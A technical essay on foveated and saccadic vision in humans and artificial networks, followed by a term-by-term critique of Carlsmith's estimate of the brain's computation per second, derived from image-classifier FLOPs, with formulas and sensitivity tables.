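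Saccades are short. *Neural activity in the human anterior thalamus during natural vision* reports a median duration of 27 milliseconds, with some of the longest at about 80. The image sweeps across the retina during a saccade, but people hardly notice, partly because the brain suppresses its response to the sweep. According to *Increasing suppression of saccade-related transients along the human visual hierarchy*, later visual areas suppress this response more than early ones.

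Visual processing continues during saccades despite suppression. *During natural viewing, neural processing of visual targets continues throughout saccades* recorded brain activity while people looked for targets in a video game, and found that processing of the targets began before a saccade and continued through it. Even shutting vision down completely during saccades would save little computation, because three saccades of 27 milliseconds each take up only 8% of a second.

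Each fixation takes a new sample, so eye movements reduce the saving from foveation. Ten fixations on a still scene, which take about three seconds, would reduce the factor of 1,150 to 115. The loss is smaller in a moving scene, because a system with foveal sharpness across the whole visual field would also have to keep taking new samples.

### What foveation saves in artificial networks

Blauch and colleagues built an interface, FOVI, that samples a picture according to M(r) and passes the result to an ordinary network. They fitted it to two vision transformers that others had trained. Each network received 64 patches, smaller and denser near the fixation point, instead of 196 equal ones. They retrained part of each network to handle this input. They chose fixation points at random near the middle of the picture and averaged the scores when they used more than one.

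| Network | Fixations | Billion FLOPs per picture | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, full picture | 1 | 172.4 | 87.1 |
| Large, foveated | 1 | 58.4 | 84.4 |
| Large, foveated | 3 | 175.3 | 85.3 |
| Small, full picture | 1 | 6.2 | 79.4 |
| Small, foveated | 1 | 2.0 | 70.0 |
| Small, evenly shrunken picture | 1 | 2.0 | 69.3 |
| Small, foveated | 3 | 6.1 | 73.5 |

(These totals appear to count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, a common convention, so they would be about twice as large if counted separately. The ratios are unaffected.)

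With one fixation, the large network used about a third of the computation it needed for the full picture, and its accuracy was 2.7 points lower. It read only a thirteenth of the pixels, but a transformer's computation depends mainly on the number of patches, which fell by two-thirds. Sampling fewer pixels therefore doesn't necessarily reduce FLOPs in proportion. With three fixations, the network used about as much computation as it did for the full picture, and its accuracy was still 1.8 points lower.

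Foveation contributed little to these results, and nearly all of the saving came from using less input. When the researchers shrank the picture evenly to the same number of pixels, the small network was only 0.7 points less accurate than with foveated sampling.

ImageNet is poorly suited to showing a larger benefit from foveated vision, because the photographer has usually pointed the camera at the object and moved close enough for it to fill much of the frame. The benefit should grow with the size of the scene. Blauch and colleagues calculate that processing 20 fixations of 64 × 64 samples takes about a hundredth of the FLOPs of one pass over a picture 1,024 pixels wide, though they didn't test accuracy at that size.

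Foveation may also help a network learn. In *Simulated Cortical Magnification Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2025) trained networks on first-person video with the centre of each frame enlarged. On one set of objects, this raised a small network's accuracy from 60.8% to 63.4%, apparently in part because the objects looked bigger. Blurring the edges without enlarging the centre helped much less.

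In *HiResNets*, Mall, Jain and Henriques (2026) tested foveation on video from head-worn cameras at resolutions up to full HD. Their networks keep a detailed record of the frame throughout. Each group of layers chooses a focus point, processes a warped view that is sharp only around that point, and writes its results back into the record. The warped view's dimensions grow with the logarithms of the frame's width W and height H, so the computation needed to filter it is proportional to log W × log H instead of W × H.

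The gain was mostly in small objects. On one set of videos, at a resolution of 1,200 pixels, a HiResNet scored 45 on small objects and 36 on large ones, compared with 36 and 35 for YOLOv11, a widely used detector. Mall and colleagues report running times but not FLOPs. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the frame's width, much more slowly than its area but much faster than the logarithmic formula suggests. The formula covers only the filtering, but the network also has to warp each view and copy results into the full record, and at high resolutions these steps take about as long as the filtering.

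### Choosing where to look

A foveated system needs a way to select its next fixation. Selecting one focus point for the whole network, instead of a new one for each group of layers, reduced the accuracy of HiResNets by more than 7%, and always using the centre of the frame reduced it further.

Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, tried a method that needs no extra training. It uses DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. DINO gives each patch of a picture a weight that determines how much the patch contributes to its summary of the whole, and the highest weights tend to fall where people look. The researchers revealed each picture in ten steps, each time uncovering a small square around the highest remaining weight, and had the network classify what was visible.

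The network recovered most of its full-picture accuracy with less than half of the pixels, and needed fewer pixels than with randomly placed squares. As it stands, the method saves no computation, because DINO has to process the whole picture to produce the weights before classifying any part of it. Dallain and colleagues don't give FLOPs, but they found that weights from a shrunken picture with 64 patches worked almost as well as weights from the full 196. If the network then classified half of the full-size patches in a single pass, the two passes together would take roughly 80% of the computation of one pass over the whole picture.

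The places people look aren't always the best ones for classifying an image, because people also look at things for reasons other than naming them. When Dallain's team chose the squares with a model trained to predict where people look, accuracy was about 5% lower than when they used DINO's weights.

AdaptiveNN, a system that Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, learns where to look. It processes a picture as follows:

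1. A network takes a quick look at a shrunken copy of the picture and produces a summary, s.
2. A second network uses s to choose a location.
3. The main network processes a small patch at that location at full sharpness and updates the summary.
4. Another network estimates how much a further look would improve the answer. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system stops and answers. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

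Ordinary training can't adjust the choice of location, because a small change to the network's weights doesn't produce a smooth change in which patch it processes. Wang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, rewarding each fixation by how much it reduced the system's classification error. Training required no recordings of human gaze.

An ordinary transformer, DeiT-S, reached 81.6% accuracy on ImageNet with 15.5 billion FLOPs per picture. AdaptiveNN matched this with an average of 2.86 billion, or 5.4 times fewer. With ResNet-50 as its main network, it matched the ordinary version's 79.1% with 3.37 billion FLOPs instead of 12.1 billion. These comparisons are somewhat generous to AdaptiveNN because they use the ordinary networks at their most accurate settings, where extra computation adds little accuracy. On road scenes, where a sign may occupy a tiny part of the picture, AdaptiveNN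 reduced computation 28-fold. This fits the worked example, in which the benefit of foveation grows with the width of the field.

Much of the saving comes from stopping early on easy pictures, which requires a reliable way to tell when to stop. In the experiments with DINO, the network often reached the right answer and then changed it after seeing more. Counting a picture as correct if the network was right at any step gave a higher score than using full pictures, but reaching that score in practice would require a way to choose which answer to keep. How widely DINO spread its weights over a picture poorly predicted how many looks the network would need.

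Sulewski and colleagues used MEG and eye tracking to test whether people look longer at things that are harder to recognise. Five people explored 4,080 photographs for four seconds each. Their fixations tended to be longer on patches that were easier for an artificial network to classify, on patches that another network scored as memorable, and on things that people were likely to mention when describing the picture. Differences in the speed of processing in the ventral stream didn't explain how long people looked. The researchers conclude that people linger to remember what they see. The length of a fixation is therefore a poor measure of how much visual processing it involves.

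### Memory across fixations

FOVI combines its glimpses with a simple average of the scores for each category. In early tests, this worked at least as well as recurrent networks trained to combine the glimpses. Averaging is enough to name one object in a still picture, but it doesn't record where anything was. A person needs that information to reach for a cup they looked at a second ago. AdaptiveNN's summary can hold more information, and updating it is a form of recurrence because each update depends on the previous summary.

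It is unclear how much of this memory is in visual cortex. Amme (2025), in *Encoding Fixation Specific Visual Information*, predicted people's MEG responses from an artificial network's features of the patch they were looking at. Adding features of the previous patch didn't improve the predictions, so there was no sign that visual information carried over. Sulewski and colleagues likewise describe information in the ventral stream as largely overwritten when the eyes move.

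*During natural vision, semantic novelty modulates fixation-related processing in primate cortex* found that the brain's response to a fixation varied with how much the new patch differed in meaning from the previous one, so the brain must retain some information about the previous patch. The study used recordings of 3.4 million saccades by people watching films, along with smaller sets of recordings from electrodes inside human and monkey brains. The effect appeared in frontal areas before it appeared in visual areas at the back of the head.

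The two findings may be compatible. MEG recordings from a few people could miss a weak trace, and visual cortex could discard the details of a glimpse while other areas keep its meaning and send signals back. If so, a model of the ventral stream could treat each fixation almost separately, but a model of scene perception would also need memory outside that stream. Neither finding shows how much computation that memory requires.

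The brain can also get information about the next target before the eyes reach it, because the target is usually already visible, though blurred, at the edge of the current view. *Humans anticipate high-level visual information during active vision* reports that brain activity just before a fixation already reflects high-level features of the target, but not low-level ones. This activity came mainly from the hippocampus and nearby areas, not from early visual cortex.

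### Flashed pictures and a moving eye

Most evidence on the timing of recognition comes from experiments in which a picture suddenly appears in front of a still eye. Researchers have often assumed that the eye landing on a new spot has the same effect as such a flash. In *Saccade Onset, Not Fixation Onset, Best Explains Early Sensory Responses*, Amme, Sulewski and colleagues tested this with recordings of five people who freely explored 4,080 photographs. They examined the M100, an early response in visual cortex about 100 milliseconds after its trigger.

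If the landing triggers the M100, the response should follow the landing by the same interval however long the saccade took. If the start of the saccade triggers it, the response should come sooner after the landing when the saccade was longer. The researchers also tried hypothetical trigger times before, between and after these two events:

t(α) = t_landing + α × (t_landing − t_start)

An α of 0 is the moment the eye lands, and an α of −1 is the start of the saccade. For each value, the researchers averaged the responses timed from that moment and measured how well the average matched the individual responses. The start of the saccade explained both the timing and the strength of the M100 better than the landing did.

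In *Investigating Saccade-Onset Locked EEG Signatures of Face Perception during Free-Viewing*, Nolte, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) found something similar in 33 people who explored a virtual city. The early response was more sharply defined when timed from the start of the saccade.

Part of this advantage could come from the eye tracking. *Systematic classification differences across eye movement detection algorithms* shows that software detects the start of a saccade more reliably than its end. Errors in the landing time would blur any average measured from the landing, even if the brain responded to the landing. They would also make the response seem to come too soon after saccades whose duration the software overestimated. Saccades differ in duration by tens of milliseconds, so the errors would have to be large to account for the whole effect.

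Amme and colleagues also found that responses to saccades and to newly shown pictures had similar patterns over the cortex but opposite magnetic directions. They take this as a sign that the brain's own signals about the eye movement help shape the early response. But the image starts sweeping across the retina when the saccade starts, so some of the response may be a reaction to that motion. Other researchers still defend the comparison with flashes. In a reply to one such defence, Rucci, Kagan and colleagues (2025) argue that vision also uses the retinal changes that all kinds of eye movement produce.

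Absolute times measured with flashed pictures may not carry over to natural viewing. Thorpe's 150 milliseconds and Kar's object solution times are counted from the appearance of a picture that the viewer had no chance to preview. In natural viewing, the timing of the early response starts a median of 27 milliseconds before the eye lands, which is nearly as long as the 30-millisecond delay that Kar's team found for challenge images. However, that delay is a difference between two groups of pictures shown in the same way, so changing the starting point would shift the times for both groups equally and leave the delay unchanged.

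A preview might shorten the delay. If the brain starts processing a difficult object at the edge of view, some of the recurrent processing might be finished before the eye lands on it. The monkeys in Kar's experiment saw each picture appear suddenly and kept their eyes still, so the results can't show whether this happens.

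## What the gaps do to estimates of computation per second

The differences between visual cortex and a single-image classifier change an estimate of the brain's computation only if they change one of the numbers used to calculate it. Carlsmith's 2020 estimate from visual cortex is a functional estimate, which takes the computation needed by a machine that does the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. It uses few enough numbers to check one at a time.

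### From one classifier to a whole brain

Carlsmith starts with EfficientNet-B2, a convolutional network designed to need few operations. According to *EfficientNet* (2019), it takes 1.0 billion FLOPs per picture, and the right label is among its five best guesses for 94.9% of ImageNet pictures. The better of the two people in Russakovsky's comparison had the same score. The calculation then has three steps:

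1. Run the network on ten images per second, which takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
2. Multiply by 10, 100 or 1,000, because the network falls short of people in ways that its ImageNet score doesn't reveal. The factor of 10 allows for the size of the input, since the network receives about 150,000 numbers and the optic nerve has about a million fibres. The factor of 100 is roughly the extra cost of BiT-L, a larger network that copes better with ObjectNet's photographs. The factor of 1,000 adds another tenfold for further improvements, a number that Carlsmith admits he made up.
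3. Divide by the share of the brain's capacity that goes to classifying images. Carlsmith puts visual cortex at 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons and V1 at 0.3% to 3%. He then credits image classification with 10% of visual cortex, 1% of visual cortex, or 1% of V1.

| Estimate | Share of visual cortex | Share of the brain | Human-level factor | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
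| Low | 10% | 0.1–1% | 10 | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01–0.1% | 100 | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003–0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

The tenfold range within each row comes from uncertainty about the number of neurons in human V1. A 1995 estimate was about 300 million, but newer counts in chimpanzees suggest the true number could be up to ten times higher.

Carlsmith gives these results little weight. Visual cortex does much more than classify images, and some of its activity is unrelated to the image. In mice, the V1 neurons that respond to pictures also reflect the animal's movements, and their response to a landmark depends on where the mouse thinks it is. In recordings from 307 monkey V1 neurons, the picture explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons.

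He also doubted that the classifiers of 2020 had reached human level. Tiny changes to a picture could fool them, and their performance fell by 40–45% on ObjectNet. They chose among 1,000 categories, while people know 30,000 by one generous estimate.

His deepest doubt is whether the credited share has a true value. He compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Even an answer as cautious as "at least a millionth" may be wrong, because the question may have no answer.

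His preferred method, which counts signals between neurons, suggests that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. The estimate from visual cortex exceeds 10¹⁷ only if human-level classification takes about 1,000 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 and accounts for only about 1% of what V1 does. He takes this as only weak evidence that his range isn't far too low.

### The effect of each term

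The whole calculation fits in one formula:

F = C × r × k / s

F is the whole brain's computation in FLOP/s, C is the classifier's FLOPs per image, and r is the number of images per second. The human-level factor is k, and s is the share of the brain's capacity credited to the task. With s at 0.03%, near the middle of Carlsmith's middle row, the result is

10⁹ × 10 × 100 / 0.0003 = 3.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

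The next table varies one factor at a time. The image rates and the eight recurrent steps are assumed. Three images per second is about one per fixation, 30 is a common video frame rate, and 60 is slightly above the roughly 50 flashes per second at which people stop seeing a light flicker. The other multipliers come from measurements and worked examples with other networks, so applying them to EfficientNet-B2 is also an assumption.

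| Change | Multiplier | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (10 images per second, one pass each) | 1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 3 images per second | 0.3 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| 30 images per second | 3 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 60 images per second | 6 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| A quarter more processing per image | 1.25 | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Eight recurrent steps per image | 15 | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Foveated input, one fixation per image | 0.34 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
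| Foveated input, three fixations per image | 1.02 | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Video network on successive 16-frame clips | 1.8 | 6.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Video network run again for every new frame | 29 | 9.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Credited share of 1% | 0.03 | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Credited share of 0.003% | 10 | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ |

The credited share affects the estimate most. Carlsmith's values for it range from 0.003% to 1%, which changes the estimate about 330-fold. Going from 3 to 60 images per second changes the estimate 20-fold, and even the least efficient way of running a video network raises it only 29-fold. The number of neurons used for visual cortex, which is unrelated to how vision works, changes it tenfold.

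A video network's computation is already measured per second of footage, so that figure replaces both C and r. Multiplying the computation for a 16-frame clip by ten, as if the clip were a single image, would count most frames several times and make the result about five times too high.

### Loops and image rate compete for time

The factors for image rate and recurrence can't simply be multiplied together. Sixty images per second with eight steps each would be 480 steps per second, or about 2 milliseconds per step. That is much shorter than the roughly 10 milliseconds between the first responses of successive visual areas.

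If a step takes at least 10 milliseconds, an area can perform at most 100 steps per second, whether it processes ten images with ten steps each or 100 images with one step each. If lateral filters double the computation in each step, the area does at most 20 times as much computation as a classifier that makes ten single passes per second. Local loops that take only 5 milliseconds would raise this limit to 40 times. The limit doesn't depend on how many images per second continuous vision is equivalent to.

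The true multiplier for recurrence is probably much smaller. The 30-millisecond delay that Kar's team measured suggests about a quarter more processing, and only for difficult pictures. Spoerer and colleagues found that recurrent and feedforward networks with the same average computation were about equally accurate, which would make the multiplier 1.

### Foveation is already in the input

Carlsmith's input factor of 10 already includes the saving from foveated vision, because it compares the classifier's input with the fibres of the optic nerve, which carry a foveated image. Dividing the result by three for foveation would count that saving twice.

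The factor of 10 is also generous. *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) lists EfficientNet-B2's input as 260 pixels wide, which gives 202,800 numbers per image, and a million fibres is only about five times as many.

Extra categories would add little computation. If the last layer scores each category from 1,400 features, adding 29,000 categories would take 29,000 × 1,400 × 2 = 81 million FLOPs, less than a tenth of the network's total. But telling so many categories apart might need better features from the earlier layers, which could take much more computation.

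### The choice of classifier

The formula's figure for computation per image depends on which classifier one picks, even though anyone can count a given network's operations. Networks with similar accuracy differ widely in how much computation they need. For example, ResNet-152 takes about ten times as many FLOPs as EfficientNet-B2. The figure of 1.0 billion for EfficientNet-B2 also appears to count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, and counting them separately would double it.

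*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a blog post, uses the same method with a far more expensive classifier. CoAtNet-7 takes 2.6 trillion FLOPs per image. The post runs it on ten images per second, adds no human-level factor, and credits it with all of V1, or 0.33% of the brain's neurons:

2.6 × 10¹² × 10 × 1 / 0.0033 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

This falls within Carlsmith's middle range, but it's weak confirmation. The post's figure for computation per image is 2,600 times Carlsmith's, and its other two assumptions happen to cancel most of the difference. Its author also concludes that the premise fails, because visual cortex does much that CoAtNet-7 doesn't, such as combining views from successive fixations and following motion. With CoAtNet-7 in place of EfficientNet-B2 and nothing else changed, Carlsmith's middle estimate would rise to almost 10¹⁹.

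Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given accuracy. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) found that a record score on ImageNet at first takes a large number of FLOPs, but other networks soon match it with far fewer. The EfficientNet family needed up to 16 times fewer than earlier networks of similar accuracy. The last few points of accuracy still take much more computation. EfficientNet-B6 labels 84.0% of pictures correctly on its first guess, compared with 80.1% for B2, but uses 19 times as many FLOPs.

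Smaller networks are now available. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), which compares networks that identify trees from their bark, implies that MobileNetV4-Conv-Small needs about 187 million multiply-accumulates (a multiplication followed by an addition) per picture, less than a fifth as many as EfficientNet-B2. Identifying bark is a much narrower test than ImageNet, so the two networks aren't interchangeable here.

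Fewer operations don't always make a network faster. EfficientNet-B2 processed 279 images per second on a graphics chip in the 2020 comparison that lists its input size. ResNet-50 uses about four times as many operations per image but processed 536 images per second on the same chip. *Beyond MACs* (Nottebaum, Dunnhofer and Micheloni, 2026) reports the same pattern in two small test networks. One needed 463 million multiply-accumulates per image and processed 12,722 images per second, while the other needed 42 million and processed 10,526.

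The slower network in that test filtered each map separately, which reduces arithmetic but leaves the chip idle while it loads data from memory. EfficientNets use the same technique, so an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s based on an EfficientNet can understate the hardware needed. Carlsmith sets this problem aside by assuming that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough.

### A rate from glances and an accuracy from unhurried labelling

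The rate of ten images per second comes from people recognising pictures at a glance, while the 94.9% accuracy comes from Russakovsky's practised labeller, who had no time limit. Carlsmith mentions that labelling takes much longer, but he doesn't adjust the calculation.

Suppose the labeller spent 30 seconds on each picture, enough time for about 100 fixations. If the rate also came from labelling, r would be one image per 30 seconds and the middle estimate would fall 300-fold, to about 10¹³ FLOP/s. That reduction is too large, because the labeller spent much of the time searching the list of categories. But the original estimate is still too high, because it combines the speed of a glance with the accuracy of careful study.

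The result also falls if both numbers come from glances. Carlsmith cites a 2018 experiment in which people saw pictures for 200 milliseconds, and networks beat them by more than five percentage points on undistorted pictures. If people's performance in that experiment is the standard, no human-level factor is needed, and the middle estimate falls 100-fold, to 3.3 × 10¹³.

ObjectNet is a harder standard, but Mayo and colleagues found that ViT-L/16 was nearly always right on the pictures that people recognise fastest. A transformer of that size takes about 60 times as many FLOPs as EfficientNet-B2 when both are counted the same way. Carlsmith's middle factor of 100 therefore seems reasonable for recognising everyday objects at a glance from unusual angles.

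The same network got more than half of the pictures for which people needed 10 seconds wrong. Matching people on these pictures would require a higher human-level factor, but the estimate would also have to use a lower rate, one picture every 10 seconds instead of ten per second. That rate is 100 times lower, so the factor could rise another 100-fold without raising the estimate.

### Counting recurrence twice

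The formula can account for recurrence in two ways. We can add the computation for the extra steps to the classifier's computation, or we can credit a feedforward classifier with a smaller share of what visual cortex does. Either adjustment can be right, but making both for the same activity counts it twice.

A hypothetical brain does 10,000 units of work per second. Its visual cortex does 100 of them: 40 for the first sweep of recognition, 40 for later recurrent steps that also serve recognition, and 20 for other tasks. In this example, we assume that a machine needs one unit of computation for each unit of the brain's work.

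| Work the machine does | Work credited to the machine | Estimate for the whole brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sweep (40) | First sweep (0.4%) | 10,000 |
| All of recognition (80) | All of recognition (0.8%) | 10,000 |
| All of recognition (80) | First sweep (0.4%) | 20,000 |
| First sweep (40) | All of recognition (0.8%) | 5,000 |

The first two rows give the right answer because the computation count and the share cover the same work. In the third row, the count includes the recurrent steps but the share leaves them out, so the estimate doubles. The fourth row has the opposite error, with the recurrent steps in the share but not in the count, so its estimate is too low.

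Carlsmith defines the share as the capacity that visual cortex devotes to tasks like image classification when it performs them. This includes any loops that serve those tasks, so the computation they require belongs in the human-level factor and the share should stay as it is. The human-level factor may already cover them. If people use loops to recognise objects from odd angles, the computation of a larger network that recognises the same objects already includes what it needs for that ability. Multiplying by 100 for the larger network and then by 15 for eight recurrent steps would count the same ability twice.

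It's especially easy to make this mistake if the share comes from how well a network predicts neural activity. Carlsmith suggests such a figure for V1. In about half of the neurons, the picture explains 28% of the variation in firing, and classifiers can predict about half of that, so

0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 7%.

If he had credited the classifier with 7% of V1 instead of 1%, his high estimate would have fallen sevenfold, to between 5 × 10¹⁵ and 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. But a share calculated this way excludes activity the network predicts badly, and feedforward networks are worst at predicting late activity, where recurrence is most likely to matter. Any recurrent activity the network missed would already have lowered the share and raised the estimate, so adding more computation for recurrence would count it twice. Predicted variation is also a doubtful measure of capacity, because a neuron can vary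 for reasons that take hardly any computation.

The same care applies to other missing tasks. EfficientDet-D7, a network that both names and locates the objects in a picture, takes about 300 times as many FLOPs as EfficientNet-B2. Visual cortex also locates objects, so using EfficientDet-D7 in the middle estimate should also raise the share. The estimate would be 10¹⁸ FLOP/s if the share stayed the same, or 10¹⁷ if it rose tenfold (an assumed figure).

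Experts disagree about how well anyone could measure the share. In Open Philanthropy's interview notes, Shim says it may be possible to quantify how much of V1's anatomy the feedforward account covers, but quite difficult to do so for V1's function. Storrs, also interviewed by Open Philanthropy, was more hopeful about a related question. She thought it possible to estimate, to within a couple of orders of magnitude, the computation needed to simulate the parts of V1's activity that matter for its function. That uncertainty would still be larger than most of the changes in the table above.

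### Reasons for higher and lower estimates

The main argument for a higher estimate is that the classifier leaves out much of what visual cortex does. Storrs expects that a network able to do more of it would have to be more powerful. In the formula, the work the classifier leaves out lowers the share and so raises the total. This assumes that the omitted work needs about as much computation per neuron as classification does, which nobody has shown.

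Visual cortex also keeps learning, while a classifier's weights usually stay fixed after training. By Carlsmith's figures, training ResNet-152 took about 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a billion times as many as classifying one picture. Spread over 18 years, that is about 18 billion FLOP/s. Running the network on ten images per second takes 100 billion FLOP/s, so learning may add less than a fifth to the estimate. A brain might need more, since it learns many things besides 1,000 image categories.

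A common argument for a lower estimate is that neurons are slow and unreliable, so cortex may need many of them to represent one quantity reliably, while a computer doesn't. Carlsmith cites work suggesting that about ten variables capture most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons. This is a strong reason to lower estimates that count neurons or synapses one by one. It affects the estimate from visual cortex less, because the classifier's computation doesn't include this redundancy, and because visual cortex's share of the brain is a ratio, so the redundancy cancels out if every part of the brain is equally redundant.

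Reuse of neurons has a similarly limited effect, because loops save neurons but not operations.

Differences between brain regions don't average out when an estimate for V1 is scaled up to the whole brain. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass, and uses less than 10% of its energy. Scaling by neuron count therefore attributes most of the brain's computation to the cerebellum. In the CoAtNet-7 calculation, V1 has 0.3% of the brain's neurons but 1% of its volume, so scaling by volume instead would cut the result to about a third.

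Redundancy between frames is a better reason to lower the estimate. At 30 or 60 images per second, the formula counts the full computation for every frame, although a system could update only what has changed, at least in its early layers.

Existing classifiers also waste computation. Carlsmith cites a claim by the chip company Cerebras that, on hardware that can't skip zeros, 50% to 98% of a network's multiplications are wasted. Skipping these would cut the number of multiplications by a factor of 2 to 50.

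Overall, Carlsmith is more convinced by the reasons to think that less computation would be enough than by the reasons to think that more is necessary. He adds that it's generally easier to show that some amount is enough than to show that it's required.

### If only task performance has to match

Carlsmith's reply to many of the differences between networks and brains is that a machine only has to perform the task as well as people do. It doesn't have to process pictures the same way or make the same mistakes. On this view, IT's late activity adds to the estimate only if a machine without an equivalent performs some task worse.

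Estimates for the retina show how much this choice can matter. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, assumed that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion. He allowed 100 calculations for each detection, one for every optic nerve fibre ten times a second, which gives

10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ calculations per second.

Carlsmith also considered networks trained to predict the spikes of the retina's output cells. Scaled up to the whole retina, these would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times as much. One of them would use about 22 billion FLOP/s to predict the spikes of 2,500 cells from a picture 50 pixels wide. EfficientNet-B2 can classify ten larger colour pictures a second with less than half of that. Some of the extra computation is needed, since the retina does more than detect edges and motion. But much of it may go into reproducing exact spikes that no later task needs.

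The reply helps less with the credited share. We can use a task-only standard to judge whether a classifier is good enough, but not to estimate what fraction of the brain's capacity goes to the same task. That fraction depends on how the brain works internally, so mechanism matters again. Someone could avoid estimating it by adding up the computation machines would need for everything the brain does, but then visual cortex would no longer serve as a sample for estimating the rest.

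Several newer estimates don't start from visual cortex:

- *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's preferred figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.
- *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and uses 10¹⁶, in line with reviews that count events at synapses.
- *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) allows 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs for each of 86 billion neurons, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, and arrives at 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸.

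The last estimate is higher mainly because it counts every neuron as firing at its maximum rate. Carlsmith's preferred method assumes that neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second on average.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates the computation needed to simulate the brain's cells. In one moderately detailed version, with five compartments per neuron, simulating a human brain would require a computing cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus. That may be far more computation than is needed only to perform the same tasks as the brain.
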